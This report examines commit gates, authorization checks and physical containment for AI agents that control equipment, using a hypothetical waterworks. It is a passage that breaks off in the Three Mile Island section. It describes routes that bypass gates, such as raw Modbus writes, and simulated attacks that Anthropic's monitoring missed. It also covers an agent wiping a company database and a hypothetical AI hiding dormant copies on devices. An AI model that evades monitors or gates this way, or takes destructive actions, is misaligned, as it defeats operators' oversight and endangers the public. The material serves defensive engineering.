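# Physical containment and execution gating for AI systems that act on infrastructure

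## How an AI decision becomes a physical action

Physical containment and execution gating limit what an AI system can do to the equipment it controls. Execution gating places a check between the system's decision and the machinery, and the action goes ahead only if an authorized person has approved that exact action. Physical containment places a physical barrier, such as a shut valve or a disconnected cable, between the action and whatever it could harm. Engineers can combine the two so that nothing runs unless the action has been approved and the barrier is in place.

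This report concerns AI agents, which choose actions and issue them through software tools or control interfaces, unlike plain chatbots, which only return text. An agent might start a pump, open a circuit breaker or shut down servers on a cloud platform. A chain of software and hardware carries each command from the agent to the machine, and any safeguard has to be placed somewhere along that chain.

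### From text to a turning pump

At a hypothetical waterworks, a sensor at the intake detects cloudier water than usual, and an agent proposes raising the dose of a treatment chemical from 10 to 25 milligrams per litre (mg/l).

If the agent is built on a large language model (LLM), the proposal begins as text. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes this step. Software combines a fixed prompt, which defines the agent's job, with current data from the plant. The model replies with text, which a program parses into a structured form that other software can use, such as a command line or a short record of named fields. In the waterworks, the record would hold the operation ("set dose"), the pump it applies to and the number 25.

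The record then goes out as a tool call, a request that another program carry out a named function. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory automation system in which each module has its own tool server. The server follows the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. It offers the module's skills to the agents and performs them through OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial equipment. The agents can compare the expected state of the factory with the actual one, work out what failed and reroute production, even if nobody programmed a response to that failure. For the same reason, nobody can list in advance every command that such an agent will issue.

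An agent's tools also limit what it can notice. The Swedish research institute RISE had AI agents monitor a simulated timber kiln, diagnose faults and request measures within preset limits. When a humidity sensor began to drift, none of the models RISE tried identified the fault, and the simulated timber was damaged without any alarm, according to etn.se's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn*. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, remarked that an agent is exactly as good as its tools let it see, and exactly as dangerous as its tools let it act. Likewise, if the intake sensor at the waterworks is wrong, the agent's proposal to dose 25 mg/l may be wrong even if its reasoning is sound.

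Supervisory software sits below the tool server. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the usual types in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Operational technology means programmable systems that act on the physical world or manage devices that do. A plant on a single site, such as a water treatment works, typically has a distributed control system (DCS). Long-distance networks, such as pipelines or a town's water mains, use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which gathers readings from remote sites into one control centre. Both show human operators the state of the plant on screens and send set points, or target values, down to the equipment. The agent's 25 becomes a set point at this layer.

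The controller is an industrial computer, often a programmable logic controller (PLC), that repeatedly reads sensors, compares the readings with the set point and adjusts its output. Suppose that 400 cubic metres of water pass through the works each hour. One milligram per litre is one gram per cubic metre, so a dose of 10 mg/l takes 4 kilograms of chemical an hour and a dose of 25 mg/l takes 10. If the pump's delivery is proportional to its speed, the controller has to run the pump two and a half times as fast for the higher dose. According to NIST, such control loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes, and some processes need a speed and regularity that people cannot reliably supply. Many AI systems cannot supply them either, so it makes sense for such a system to change the set point and leave the loop to the controller.

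The last component is the actuator, the device that produces the physical effect. Here it is the dosing pump with its motor; elsewhere it may be a valve or a breaker. NIST warns that many devices and protocols at this end of the chain offer no authentication, so a forged reading or command can pass for a genuine one. A simple pump drive runs at the speed set by its input signal, whether that signal originated with an engineer, an agent or an intruder.

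Any link in the chain can drop the command without changing the water until the pump turns at the new rate. The commit point is the last moment when this is true. After it, the chemical is in the water and somebody has to deal with the consequences. For chlorine, Cognizant's *Smarter Chlorination* (2026), which describes research at the IT company's AI laboratory, explains that too little lets harmful microorganisms persist, while too much creates byproducts that studies have linked to cancers and cardiovascular disease. The concentration at a tap also depends on earlier decisions made elsewhere in the network, so a mistake may show up late and far away. Cognizant developed its dosing controllers in simulation, reasoning that nobody can experiment on a live water system.

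The agent's chain is only one of several routes to the pump. An operator can enter a new dose at a screen, an engineer can reprogram the controller from a workstation, and a technician may have a remote connection for repairs. A check inside the tool server covers only the commands that pass through that server. Security engineers call it complete mediation when every route to an effect passes through the check.

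### The layers of a control network

Engineers commonly sort the equipment along this chain with the Purdue model, which ranks devices and networks by their distance from the physical process. Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, and levels 4 and 5 hold the business computers. The model helps with security because each boundary between levels is a place for a firewall. NIST advises that firewalls permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a machine on level 4 cannot communicate directly with anything on levels 2, 1 or 0.

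In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other national agencies, from seven countries in all, jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance uses the same model to describe where AI fits, and lists both established and potential uses.

| Purdue level | Typical equipment | AI uses in the joint guidance |
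|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Supplying data to train models, mainly predictive ones, or to identify significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models inside some modern controllers, for detecting anomalies, balancing loads and maintaining a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | Mainly predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
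| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, databases of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Agents and LLMs for improving workflows; combined analysis of plant and IT data, including threat detection |

Agents and language models appear by name only in the bottom row, where they would work on data exported from the plant. CISA also prefers designs that send data out of the plant network without giving the AI system standing access back into it. A waterworks that wants its agent to change a chemical dose must therefore either build a path inward from the business network or install the agent closer to the equipment. The agencies do not forbid this, but they advise owners to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, and they write that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety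 decisions in such plants.

### What operators have put into service

At least one large plant already lets AI agents act at the lower levels, although these agents are not language models. Aramco and the Japanese automation company Yokogawa have commissioned several of them at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*. The agents run the unit that removes acid gases. Yokogawa trained them on a detailed simulator of the plant using reinforcement learning, in which software improves a control strategy by trial and error. It then introduced them to the unit one subsection at a time and connected them to the plant's existing DCS. The plant's safety and interlock functions stayed intact underneath. In preliminary results, the unit used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs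 the acid gases) and about 5% less power. These results do not show how the agents would behave in a fault that the simulator did not contain.

So far, products with language-model features have mostly given advice. In July, Emerson, a large supplier of control systems, announced five agents for power and water plants (Emerson, 2026). When the start-up of a steam turbine stalls, for example, one agent identifies the step at fault and recommends a correction, and the operator decides what to do. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* gives the launch date as autumn 2026. The water company VA Tech WABAG uses AI models of its treatment plants to predict failures such as clogged membranes. The company expects control systems to make adjustments by themselves "over time", according to Express Computer's *How AI is transforming water assets*.

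The distinction between advice and action is becoming less clear, however. Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are developing industrial agents that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions", according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*. Staff would keep control of critical decisions, so how much the agents could do on their own depends largely on which decisions count as critical.

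A research project in Stockholm shows that an agent can disturb a plant without sending any command to a pump. Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a security agent that a team at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology trained on an emulated industrial network. The agent reads six counts of network traffic per interval, infers from them how far an intruder has got, and decides on its own whether to reset a supervisory computer, one of two water-tank processes, or every machine in the supervisory and control networks at once. A reset hampers the intruder by renewing the machine's credentials and changing its address, but it can also briefly interrupt the industrial process. The team left operational safety to future work.

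None of these cases involves a language-model agent changing the chemical dose in a live waterworks. The invented example goes somewhat beyond them, though the Schneider Electric project is heading in that direction.

### Interlocks and safety instrumented systems

Industry had ways of blocking dangerous commands long before it had AI agents. The simplest is the interlock, which prevents or stops an action whenever a stated condition is not met. For example, a machine with a removable guard may have a switch that breaks the motor's circuit when the guard comes off, so the motor stops if it is running and cannot start again until the guard is back on. Interlocks can physically block a movement, interrupt an electric current, or run as logic in a controller. A permissive is a weaker check that requires a condition to be true before an action starts, but the action does not have to stop if the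 condition later becomes false.

A safety instrumented system is a larger arrangement with its own sensors, logic and actuators. Its only task is to bring the plant to a safe state, a condition in which the plant can remain without causing harm. It acts when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. At a chemical plant, a dedicated pressure sensor might trigger a dedicated shut-off valve, whatever the ordinary controller is doing. NIST notes that engineers traditionally kept such systems physically separate from the rest of the control equipment so that a failure in one would not disable the other, while some modern designs combine the two or let them communicate. A safety instrumented system responds to the state of the plant, regardless of who gave an order, so it would not stop the agent from adding extra chemical unless a measurement crossed a threshold.

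### Two contacts in series

The waterworks also checks the order itself. It treats water in batches. While a tank fills with treated water, the valve between the tank and the town main stays shut, and a reservoir supplies the town. Staff test the finished batch before they open the valve. The dosing pump is off between batches, so the agent's proposal is a request to start the pump for the next batch at 25 mg/l instead of 10.

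The pump's motor gets its current through two electrical contacts in series, one after the other on the same wire, so the motor runs only when both are closed.

A commit gate is a mechanism at the commit point that lets an action through only if it receives valid authority for that exact action. Approval for a concentration of 10 mg/l should therefore not authorize 25 mg/l, and the gate needs tests that can distinguish the two.

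The other contact closes only while a valve shuts the tank off from the town main. The shut valve is the physical containment because it keeps an overdosed batch in the tank, where staff can find the error and drain the water. The signal that reports the valve's position is the containment status. This contact is an interlock, since the pump also stops if the valve opens during a batch.

If a bad proposal isn't approved, the first contact stays open and the pump can't run. If somebody wrongly approves it, the pump discharges into a closed tank. But the contacts control only whether the pump can run. The controller sets the pump's speed, using a set point from software that the agent can reach. The contacts can also fail as a safeguard. The signal from the valve might be wrong, one fault might close both contacts, or an engineer with a good reason can bridge either contact with a piece of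 wire.

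## The commit gate

The commit gate controls the first contact at the waterworks. It must refuse a bad dose by the commit point, the last moment when anyone can refuse an action before it has any effect. That moment depends on which effect the gate is meant to prevent.

At the waterworks, the effect is treatment chemical entering the water. While the pump is off, software can change the controller's set point from 10 to 25 and back without affecting the water, so the commit point is when the contact that starts the pump closes. In a works that doses continuously, the pump is already running and a new set point takes effect as soon as the controller accepts it, so a gate only on the pump's start would not catch later changes. For an agent that manages cloud servers, the commit point is usually when the provider's interface accepts the request.

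*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an "execution boundary" in nearly the same way, as the last point at which a system can deny an action before an outside effect occurs. *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation* (2026), by the independent inventor Das, adds a practical test for industrial equipment: if a command can bypass a component, that component is not the boundary.

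*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) calls an effect reversible only if the software can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent snapshot. A file edit is reversible while it is still in a memory buffer, because the software can discard the buffer. A sent email and a chemical already added to a tank are not reversible.

Several familiar checks resemble a commit gate but don't test whether a specific command was approved. Suppose an authorized person has approved 10 mg/l and the agent sends a command for 25. A login check would pass the command because it did come from the agent. A session permission would pass it if the agent is allowed to write dose set points for the rest of the shift. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) argues more generally that proof of identity and delegated authority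 does not show that a particular request satisfies the policy in the circumstances in which it is made. A content filter, which scans a model's text for harmful material, would also pass the command because a short record about a water pump contains none.

When a command has the value 25 but the approval has 10, a log records the 25 for people to read later. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that logs help to reconstruct events but cannot prove in advance that an action will meet its conditions. The commit gate compares the command with the approval and keeps the contact open because the values differ.

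### Where the idea comes from

Databases have had commit points for decades. Suppose a payment has to move from an account in one database to an account in another. Under a procedure called two-phase commit, a coordinating program first tells both databases to prepare. Each checks that it can make the change, saves enough information to complete or cancel it, and replies yes or no. If either replies no, the payment is cancelled. If both reply yes, the coordinator records a decision to commit and tells them to make the change. Until the coordinator records its decision, the payment can be cancelled with both accounts unchanged. Once it records a decision to commit, both databases must complete the change, even if one of them crashes and has to restart first.

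Like two-phase commit in databases, a commit gate separates preparing an action from letting it take effect. In two-phase commit, however, each database votes only on whether it can make the change, whether or not anyone has authorized it. A pump also can't guarantee that it will finish, as a database can, because it may jam halfway through a batch.

Electricity companies use a two-step command for switching equipment. IEC 61850, a communication standard for substations, includes this command, known as select-before-operate, as well as direct control, in which a single message operates the device. In select-before-operate, a control room might first select a breaker and then send the command to open it. While the breaker is selected, other devices cannot operate it, according to Schneider Electric's *Control Models*. NettedAutomation's *IEC 61850 Control Model* (2013) describes a variant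 in which the selection message includes the intended position, such as "open", so that the receiving device can check it in advance.

The standard also has a version called control with enhanced security. In this version, the device also supervises the equipment's status and ends each command sequence with a closing message, according to Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security*. The name is unrelated to cyber security, as NettedAutomation's *What is “Control with Enhanced Security”?* (2015) points out.

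DNP3, a protocol common in electricity and water networks, has a similar pair of messages, Select and Operate. Under Das's proposal, the second message would have to carry current authorization for the exact point and value, so the command would fail if the value were changed between the two messages. Without this check, select-before-operate protects mainly against mix-ups, such as two control rooms working the same breaker. An agent with a valid connection can select a breaker and operate it without anyone else's approval.

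The reference monitor comes from military computing. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) described a component that intercepts each access attempt by a computer's users and programs and allows or denies it. The component must check every attempt, be tamperproof, and be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

Complete mediation means that the gate runs at every access. This is hard to achieve at the waterworks because operators, engineers and technicians have their own routes to the pump. Wu and colleagues treat complete mediation as a property of each installation, which a specification cannot supply. Das gives the example of Modbus, an old industrial protocol in which a command often just writes a number to a numbered slot in the controller's memory. A gateway may check every write from the agent, but if the same slots still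 accept raw Modbus messages, other machines on the network can bypass it. Das would have the plant close that route or list it openly as an exception. Das also suggests starting with a single route, such as the one a new AI assistant uses, and leaving the operators' hardwired panel under its existing controls for now.

The gate is protected from tampering only if neither the agent nor any software the agent can change can alter it, which is difficult to ensure if the agent and the gate run on the same computer. The gate must also be small enough to analyse thoroughly. This is a reason not to use a second language model as the gate, because nobody can yet analyse one thoroughly. Jones, whose proposal comes next, defines a commit gate as a deterministic sequence of checks, so the same input always gives the same answer.

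### Proposals for AI agents

*From Policy to Commit* (Jones, 2026) describes a gate called CommitGate, which requires any action with real consequences to carry authority that is fresh (current), scoped (limited to a stated action), attributable (traceable to whoever gave it) and non-replayable (usable only once). A refused action must produce a signed receipt in an append-only log and have no other effect. Jones claims only that a correctly built gate prevents consequential actions from running without such authority, not that it makes an AI system safe or its judgement sound.

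*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) divides the gate into two boundaries. At the first, a protected component examines the proposed action and issues authority for it if the checks succeed. At the second, a component next to where the action takes effect verifies that authority again immediately before the action runs and uses it up in the same step. The second component must not simply trust the first. A thief who copies the authority cannot use it, because the sender must also prove possession of a separate secret key.

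Das tested a Python version. All 58 tests passed, including those that tried to reuse authority, change an action after approval, or present authority at the wrong component. When 100 requests competed to use one authority, exactly one succeeded. The whole sequence took a median of 0.39 milliseconds, and the slowest run took 3.3 milliseconds. The test ran as ordinary software on a single computer, without a network or a machine attached, although the draft's subtitle refers to hardware enforcement. Das warns against treating the timings as those of protected hardware. They do suggest that the checks themselves would add little delay to a change of set point. Das would not apply the checks to the controller's fast inner loop.

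Both proposals come from individuals, Jones and Das, and neither is a standard. Jones states this in a note in the working paper. Das's documents are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards. These drafts expire within six months and carry a notice that they should be cited only as work in progress. Das also has patent applications pending on parts of the design, which could matter to a utility that wants to build it. In another Internet-Draft, *Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions*, Morrison and Whiteside (2026) propose that an industrial control system refuse an agent's command unless it carries proof of which person the agent acts for and that this person authorized the specific action on the specific piece of equipment.

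Metere's capability gate covers skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Each irreversible call goes through four recorded stages: request, decision, execution and audit. The decision comes from outside the model, from either a written policy or a person, and if the person doesn't respond, the call is refused. While a skill is unverified, every irreversible call needs such a decision. Once a trusted signer has vouched for the skill, the gate automatically approves calls that match the skill's declared operations and targets, because people who have to approve every call soon approve them without checking.

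That shortcut gives up some of the precision of a commit gate. At the waterworks, a change to 10 mg/l and a change to 250 mg/l are the same operation on the same target, so a declared skill could make either one unless its declaration also fixed the value. Metere acknowledges a similar gap in the gate's audit, which compares the log with what changed. In 27,000 simulated runs, the audit detected every fault Metere introduced and raised no false alarms. But all the faults belonged to four types the audit is designed to detect, and wrong content on an approved target is not one of them.

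*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the fullest account of what an authorization might contain, although it is about cloud systems. In its design, the agent has no passwords or keys for the equipment. It submits a proposal, which software turns into a precise contract with a target, preconditions and a way to reverse the change. A score for the possible damage then determines what approval the change needs. A written policy is enough to authorize restarting a service that stores no data, a firewall change needs automated reviewers and human signatures, and an agent may never delete audit logs, even with approval.

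An approved contract receives a signed certificate containing a fingerprint of the evidence behind the decision, the policy version in force, the identity allowed to carry out the action, and a validity period. A separate program, the broker, holds the keys and checks the certificate before acting. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simpler, related design in which the server compares the tool and its input with a short-lived certificate of what the user intended.

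He and Yu tested their design on one workstation with simulated targets. The broker's check took a median of 0.15 milliseconds, and a review by three automated validators took 185 milliseconds. The scoring software chose the same approval path as human experts in 96.8% of cases. In the rest, an action could have received a weaker or stronger review than it needed.

### A dose command, field by field

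None of these papers tests a gate on a real pump, but their designs share enough parts to build one for the waterworks. Suppose the agent proposes 25 mg/l for batch 118. The proposal's record lists the operation, the pump, the value, the units and the batch. Approval software checks the value against a fixed limit and shows the record to an authorized person. If the person approves, the software puts five fields into an authorization, signs it with a secret key and sends it to the gate with the command.

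| Field | Content for batch 118 | What the gate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Action digest | A fingerprint of the whole record, including "25 mg/l" | A command that differs from the approved one |
| Target | Dosing pump 2 | The same command sent to another pump |
| Limit | At most 30 mg/l | A dose above the limit, even if somebody approved it |
| Expiry | Five seconds after signing | A late command |
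| Nonce | A random number that is valid once | A repeated command |

The digest comes from a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short string. Changing a single character of the record changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same string. Before hashing, software must put the record into one agreed form. Otherwise 25 mg/l and 0.025 grams per litre, which are the same dose, would have different digests. For this reason, Das includes the units and the operating mode in the digest, along with the device and the value.

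The gate can verify signatures but has no key to make them, so an intruder who breaks into the gate cannot use it to sign new approvals. When the command arrives, the gate verifies the signature, recomputes the digest from the command, and then checks the other four fields. If everything matches, it marks the nonce as used, writes 25 into the controller and closes the contact.

The controller must accept dose set points only from the gate. Otherwise, the agent's software could write a set point of 250 one second after the contact closed, and the pump would deliver that dose.

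Suppose an intruder on the plant network changes 25 to 250 before the command reaches the gate. The digest then no longer matches the command, and the intruder can calculate a new digest but cannot sign it. Resending the original command for the next batch also fails, because the gate has already marked its nonce as used.

If a network fault holds the command in a queue past its expiry, the gate refuses it. The five-second limit comes from an example in Das's industrial draft. It starts when the software signs, so the person approving can take as long as necessary. Even if a queued command is still valid, Das would have the gate recheck the equipment's operating mode, since a technician may have locked the pump for repairs in the meantime.

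The gate must also refuse when it cannot complete a check, for instance because its clock has failed or it cannot read its list of used nonces. Software engineers call this "failing closed", but "blocking on failure" is clearer around electrical equipment, where a closed contact lets current flow.

### Changes between check and use

Each check is reliable only for the moment the gate makes it. If something changes between the check and the action, the gate can fail even though every check worked. Security engineers call this interval the gap between time of check and time of use.

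Two copies of the same command may arrive together. If the gate looks up the nonce and only afterwards marks it as used, both copies can get through before the gate marks it. The gate must therefore look up and mark the nonce in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Wu and colleagues tested this with a simulated financial transfer. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use one authorization produced exactly one transfer.

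Conditions at the plant can also change. Suppose the approved command had set the pump's delivery at 10 kilograms an hour instead of setting a concentration. With 400 cubic metres of water an hour, that gives 25 mg/l. If a clogged screen halves the flow to 200 cubic metres, the same delivery gives 50 mg/l. The command still matches its digest, and its signature and nonce are still valid, but the dose is above the limit of 30 mg/l.

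He and Yu's broker checks for such changes immediately before it acts. It compares the current state of the system with the evidence behind the approval and blocks the action if the difference exceeds a set margin. At the waterworks, this would mean measuring the flow again just before the pump starts. Little time would pass between the measurement and the start, but the measurement would not help if the screen clogged ten minutes into the batch. Like a permissive, the gate only controls whether the pump can start, so stopping it once it is running takes an interlock.

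Somebody may also withdraw an approval after the software has signed it. In the design by He and Yu, each round of withdrawals has a number, and the broker rejects any certificate with an old number. In their prototype, 95% of new numbers reached the brokers within 12.4 milliseconds. Until the new number arrives, a broker can still accept a withdrawn certificate. If a broker cannot get the current number at all, it refuses every action with serious consequences.

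Power can also fail after the gate marks the nonce as used but before the contact closes. The gate's records then contain a used authorization for a dose that never happened. Das acknowledges this ambiguity in the test software and suggests two-phase commit, among other methods, for real systems. At the waterworks it is better to mark the nonce first, because staff can approve a missing dose again. If the gate started the pump first, it might restart after the power cut and accept the same command twice.

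### Permitted steps that add up

A gate that checks each command separately may approve a series of commands that together produce a forbidden result. Suppose the waterworks had no fixed limit but let the dose rise by up to 5 mg/l per batch. Six approved commands could then raise it from 10 to 40 mg/l. The actual ceiling of 30 mg/l prevents this, but it works because all six commands change the same number.

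Dangerous sequences can also combine different kinds of action. He and Yu describe an agent that opens a firewall, widens an account's permissions, rolls a service back to an older version and exports its logs. Each step may be justified during an outage, but together they could expose private data. Reviewers who check one action at a time would have to notice the connection, and those reviewing the fourth step may not know about the first.

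A gate can keep a history of past actions. *Five safe actions can create a forbidden world* contrasts a gate that checks only the current call with one that uses everything already done to work out what the next action would make true. In one of its examples, three small payments together exceed a daily budget. The waterworks could similarly limit the total chemical dosed per day. At 25 mg/l the pump uses 10 kilograms an hour, so a daily allowance of 80 kilograms would permit eight hours of dosing. Das also lets a gate count an agent's tool calls and use of resources, and withhold further authority once they exceed a limit.

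If the gate keeps a history, the record must survive a restart, and the agent must be unable to reset it. If several gates control parts of the same plant, they must share the record, and a broken connection between them can then block work. Each additional rule also makes the gate larger and harder to test, which conflicts with Anderson's third requirement.

Above all, somebody has to specify the forbidden result in advance. This is easy for a daily total but much harder for a combination of valve positions that would slowly drain a reservoir, because the gate would need a model of the plant to detect it. A history therefore resolves the objection only for totals and for combinations that engineers have thought of.

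### Authority without judgement

Another objection is that a gate checks only whether somebody approved an action, not whether the approval was wise. If the intake sensor has drifted, as the humidity sensor did in RISE's simulated kiln, the agent may propose 25 mg/l for water that needs 10. The approver sees the same false reading and agrees. Every field the gate checks is then in order, so it starts the pump.

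Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not establish that the evidence is true or that the recorded intention is what the person wanted. The system designed by He and Yu can show afterwards which readings a decision relied on, but they accept that a compromised source can sign false readings. In their trials, the rate of approvals that violated the safety policy or people's intentions was 0.4%. If that rate carried over to a system with a thousand commands a day, it would approve about four bad ones a day.

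The gate still holds the pump to the dose a person approved. Without it, someone could carefully approve 10 mg/l and the pump could deliver 25 anyway. The limit also lets engineers apply their judgement beforehand, when they aren't under pressure to answer an agent. But it has to be high enough for the worst water the works expects to treat. A limit of 30 mg/l set for storms will also allow 25 on a clear day, when the water needs only 10. No field in the authorization can catch that mistake. The overdosed batch is still held behind a valve, as long as the valve is actually shut.

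## Physical containment and the signal that reports it

The second contact at the waterworks lets the pump run only while the tank valve is shut. An engineer would call the shut valve containment. Writers on AI often use "containment" to mean cutting off the AI system itself. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses it for the steps that stop a system already operating outside human control, by targeting the data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies it depends on.

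The two kinds of containment protect against different things. The shut valve holds back a bad batch whether an agent, an operator or an intruder ordered it, but the agent can still send commands to every other machine it can reach. Unplugging the agent stops its commands, but if the valve is open, the overdosed water keeps flowing to the town. The pump may keep running too, because many controllers hold their last set point until they receive a new one.

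### Barriers around the consequence

Barriers of this kind stand between the machine and whatever it could harm. All of them let something through.

| Barrier | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Shut valve below a tank | A bad batch flowing into the main | Seepage past a worn seal; overflow if the tank keeps filling |
| Interlocked enclosure around a machine | People reaching the moving parts | Noise, heat and spoiled products |
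| Power line that workers have disconnected and earthed | Current from the network reaching the workers | Small voltages that live lines nearby induce |
| Reactor containment building | Most of the radioactive material that escapes from the reactor | Gas and water in pipes that pass through the wall |

The tank valve protects only the town. An agent could still wreck the pump by running it dry, or spoil one batch after another until the reservoir runs low.

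The waterworks shuts its valve before the pump starts, but many plants rely on a valve that shuts after something has gone wrong. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains in *Emergency Isolation* that such valves reduce how long a release lasts and how much escapes. If a main carries 400 cubic metres an hour and its valve closes three minutes after the first bad water passes, 20 cubic metres will have gone through.

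### Barriers around the AI system

The simplest way to contain an agent is to give its computer no cable or radio link to the plant. No command can then reach the plant over a network, although a person can still carry one in on a memory stick. The agent can't set a dose itself, but a person can read its recommendation, such as 25 mg/l, and type it in.

A one-way data link lets the agent monitor the plant but not control it. In the usual optical version, the fibre has only a light source at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other. Readings can leave, but nothing can come back along that fibre, whatever software runs at either end. This fits what CISA has said it prefers for AI in industrial plants. The link does not keep confidential data inside the plant. If engineers install it in the opposite direction, it lets commands in and blocks outgoing readings.

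A disconnect relay is an electrically operated switch in the cable. While the relay is open, no traffic passes through it, but the agent may have another route, such as a mobile modem that a contractor left in a cabinet. Opening the relay also doesn't cancel a command that has already passed through, such as one telling a machine in the plant to change the dose at midnight. Gruetzemacher raises a more serious version of this problem, in which a hostile AI system leaves dormant copies of itself on other devices and becomes active again once people reconnect them. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends that responders remove the threat before they relax the containment.

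Many pumps and valves have a local/remote switch, often with a key. In "remote" the equipment responds to commands from the network, and in "local" it responds only to the buttons beside it. The protection this gives depends on the wiring. If the switch physically breaks the remote command circuit, the agent's commands can't reach the motor. If the switch only sends a signal to the controller, the controller's program has to block remote commands, and anyone who can change the program can remove that block.

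The gas network operator National Grid had reason not to rely on remote control to keep a valve shut. Technicians were removing a plate from a pipe when the remotely operable valve meant to isolate it unexpectedly opened, and natural gas escaped at 55 times atmospheric pressure. In *Valve Isolations* (2010), a bulletin issued while the investigation was still under way, National Grid told staff to use a manual valve wherever there was one, prove its seal and lock it shut. Where there was only a remotely operable valve, staff had to stand at the valve, close it in local control and then disable its actuator. For an electric actuator, this meant switching off the power and locking the switch.

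Selecting "local" was therefore only the first step. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, makes the same distinction in its rule for people who service machinery, which counts a line valve as an energy-isolating device but excludes push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices. A key switch may be enough to keep an agent from changing the dose during a shift, but a technician should not take the "local" setting as proof that it is safe to reach into the pump.

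### Sandboxes and software kill switches

A sandbox is software that restricts which files, programs and network addresses another program can use. It can make finer distinctions than a relay, such as letting an agent read a file without changing it. But it is virtual confinement, because its limits hold only while the confining software works and nobody has changed it. Some processors can produce cryptographic evidence of which confining software they have loaded, but the barrier is still software.

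Many products and proposals called kill switches are also software. JetStream Security's *The JetStream AI Kill Switch* (2026) describes a product that revokes an agent's permissions to use particular models, data and tools while other agents keep running. The US politicians Lieu and Moran want to give the Department of Homeland Security the authority to order a company to shut down an out-of-control AI model. DW explains that the company would do this by disabling or throttling technical processes, without a physical switch.

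Revoking a permission can stop an agent more selectively than cutting a cable. At the waterworks, it could remove the agent's access to dosing but leave its access to maintenance records. But revocation works only where a program checks the permission, and a raw Modbus message to the pump's controller would bypass that check.

### Disconnection on demand

Some vendors now propose combining software detection with physical disconnection. Goldilock, a British security company, makes a device called FireBreak that disconnects and reconnects network equipment. According to CyberSecTools, a product directory, its commands do not use the Internet Protocol. Goldilock developed a military version with the UK government's Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which says the device works at the physical layer, regardless of what data the cable carries.

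Michael Vallas, Goldilock's field chief technology officer, recommends an "air gap on demand" for AI agents. Monitoring software would watch for agents exceeding their intended limits and alert the hardware, which would immediately cut the connection. Vallas argues that human procedures are too slow, citing PocketOS, where an agent wiped the company's customer database and its backups in nine seconds. Data Centre Solutions' *Stopping AI agents from running riot* makes nearly the same recommendation.

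Both articles say that software commands should not be able to override the hardware's access rules, but in both, a software alert triggers the cut. Even a relay that opens reliably on every alert gives no protection against an attack that produces none.

Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring suggest how large this gap could be. The company ran 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the monitoring never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time. It caught the other 12 in some trials but not others. If these alerts had controlled a relay, it would have stayed closed throughout the 20 attacks that were never caught. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. Anthropic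 designed the simulated attacks specially for its test, and neither test involved an industrial plant, so the miss rate at a waterworks could be quite different.

Speed is another problem. In the PocketOS case, disconnection after ten seconds would have saved nothing. Vallas's article makes a good case against waiting for a committee, but it doesn't measure how long the proposed sequence of detection, alert and disconnection takes.

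Leaving the relay open by default would be safer. Someone at the waterworks could close it for the few minutes in which the agent submits its proposal and then open it again, so a missed alert would matter only during those minutes. In another article, Vallas similarly recommends keeping equipment disconnected until somebody needs it, and calls hardware isolation an "unhackable" barrier. A gap in a wire is hard to hack, but anybody who gains control of the remote channel that closes the gap can reconnect the agent. It would be better to let software open the relay but require a person on site to close it.

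Cutting the connection doesn't put the plant in a safe state. If the relay opens halfway through a batch, the controller may go on dosing at 25 mg/l. If the operators' screens use the same cable, staff can no longer see the dose. The waterworks therefore needs to decide beforehand what the pump does when the connection is lost. In this case the pump can stop, because the water is still in the tank.

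### Three Mile Island

Both the valve and the relay need a signal that shows whether they are actually shut or open. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 is the classic example of a signal failing to show this.

After a series of equipment failures, pressure rose in the water that cooled the reactor. A relief valve opened, as designed, to let some of the water out. When the pressure fell, the control system sent the valve a signal to close, but the valve stuck open and cooling water kept escaping.

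A control room light meant to indicate the valve's state showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

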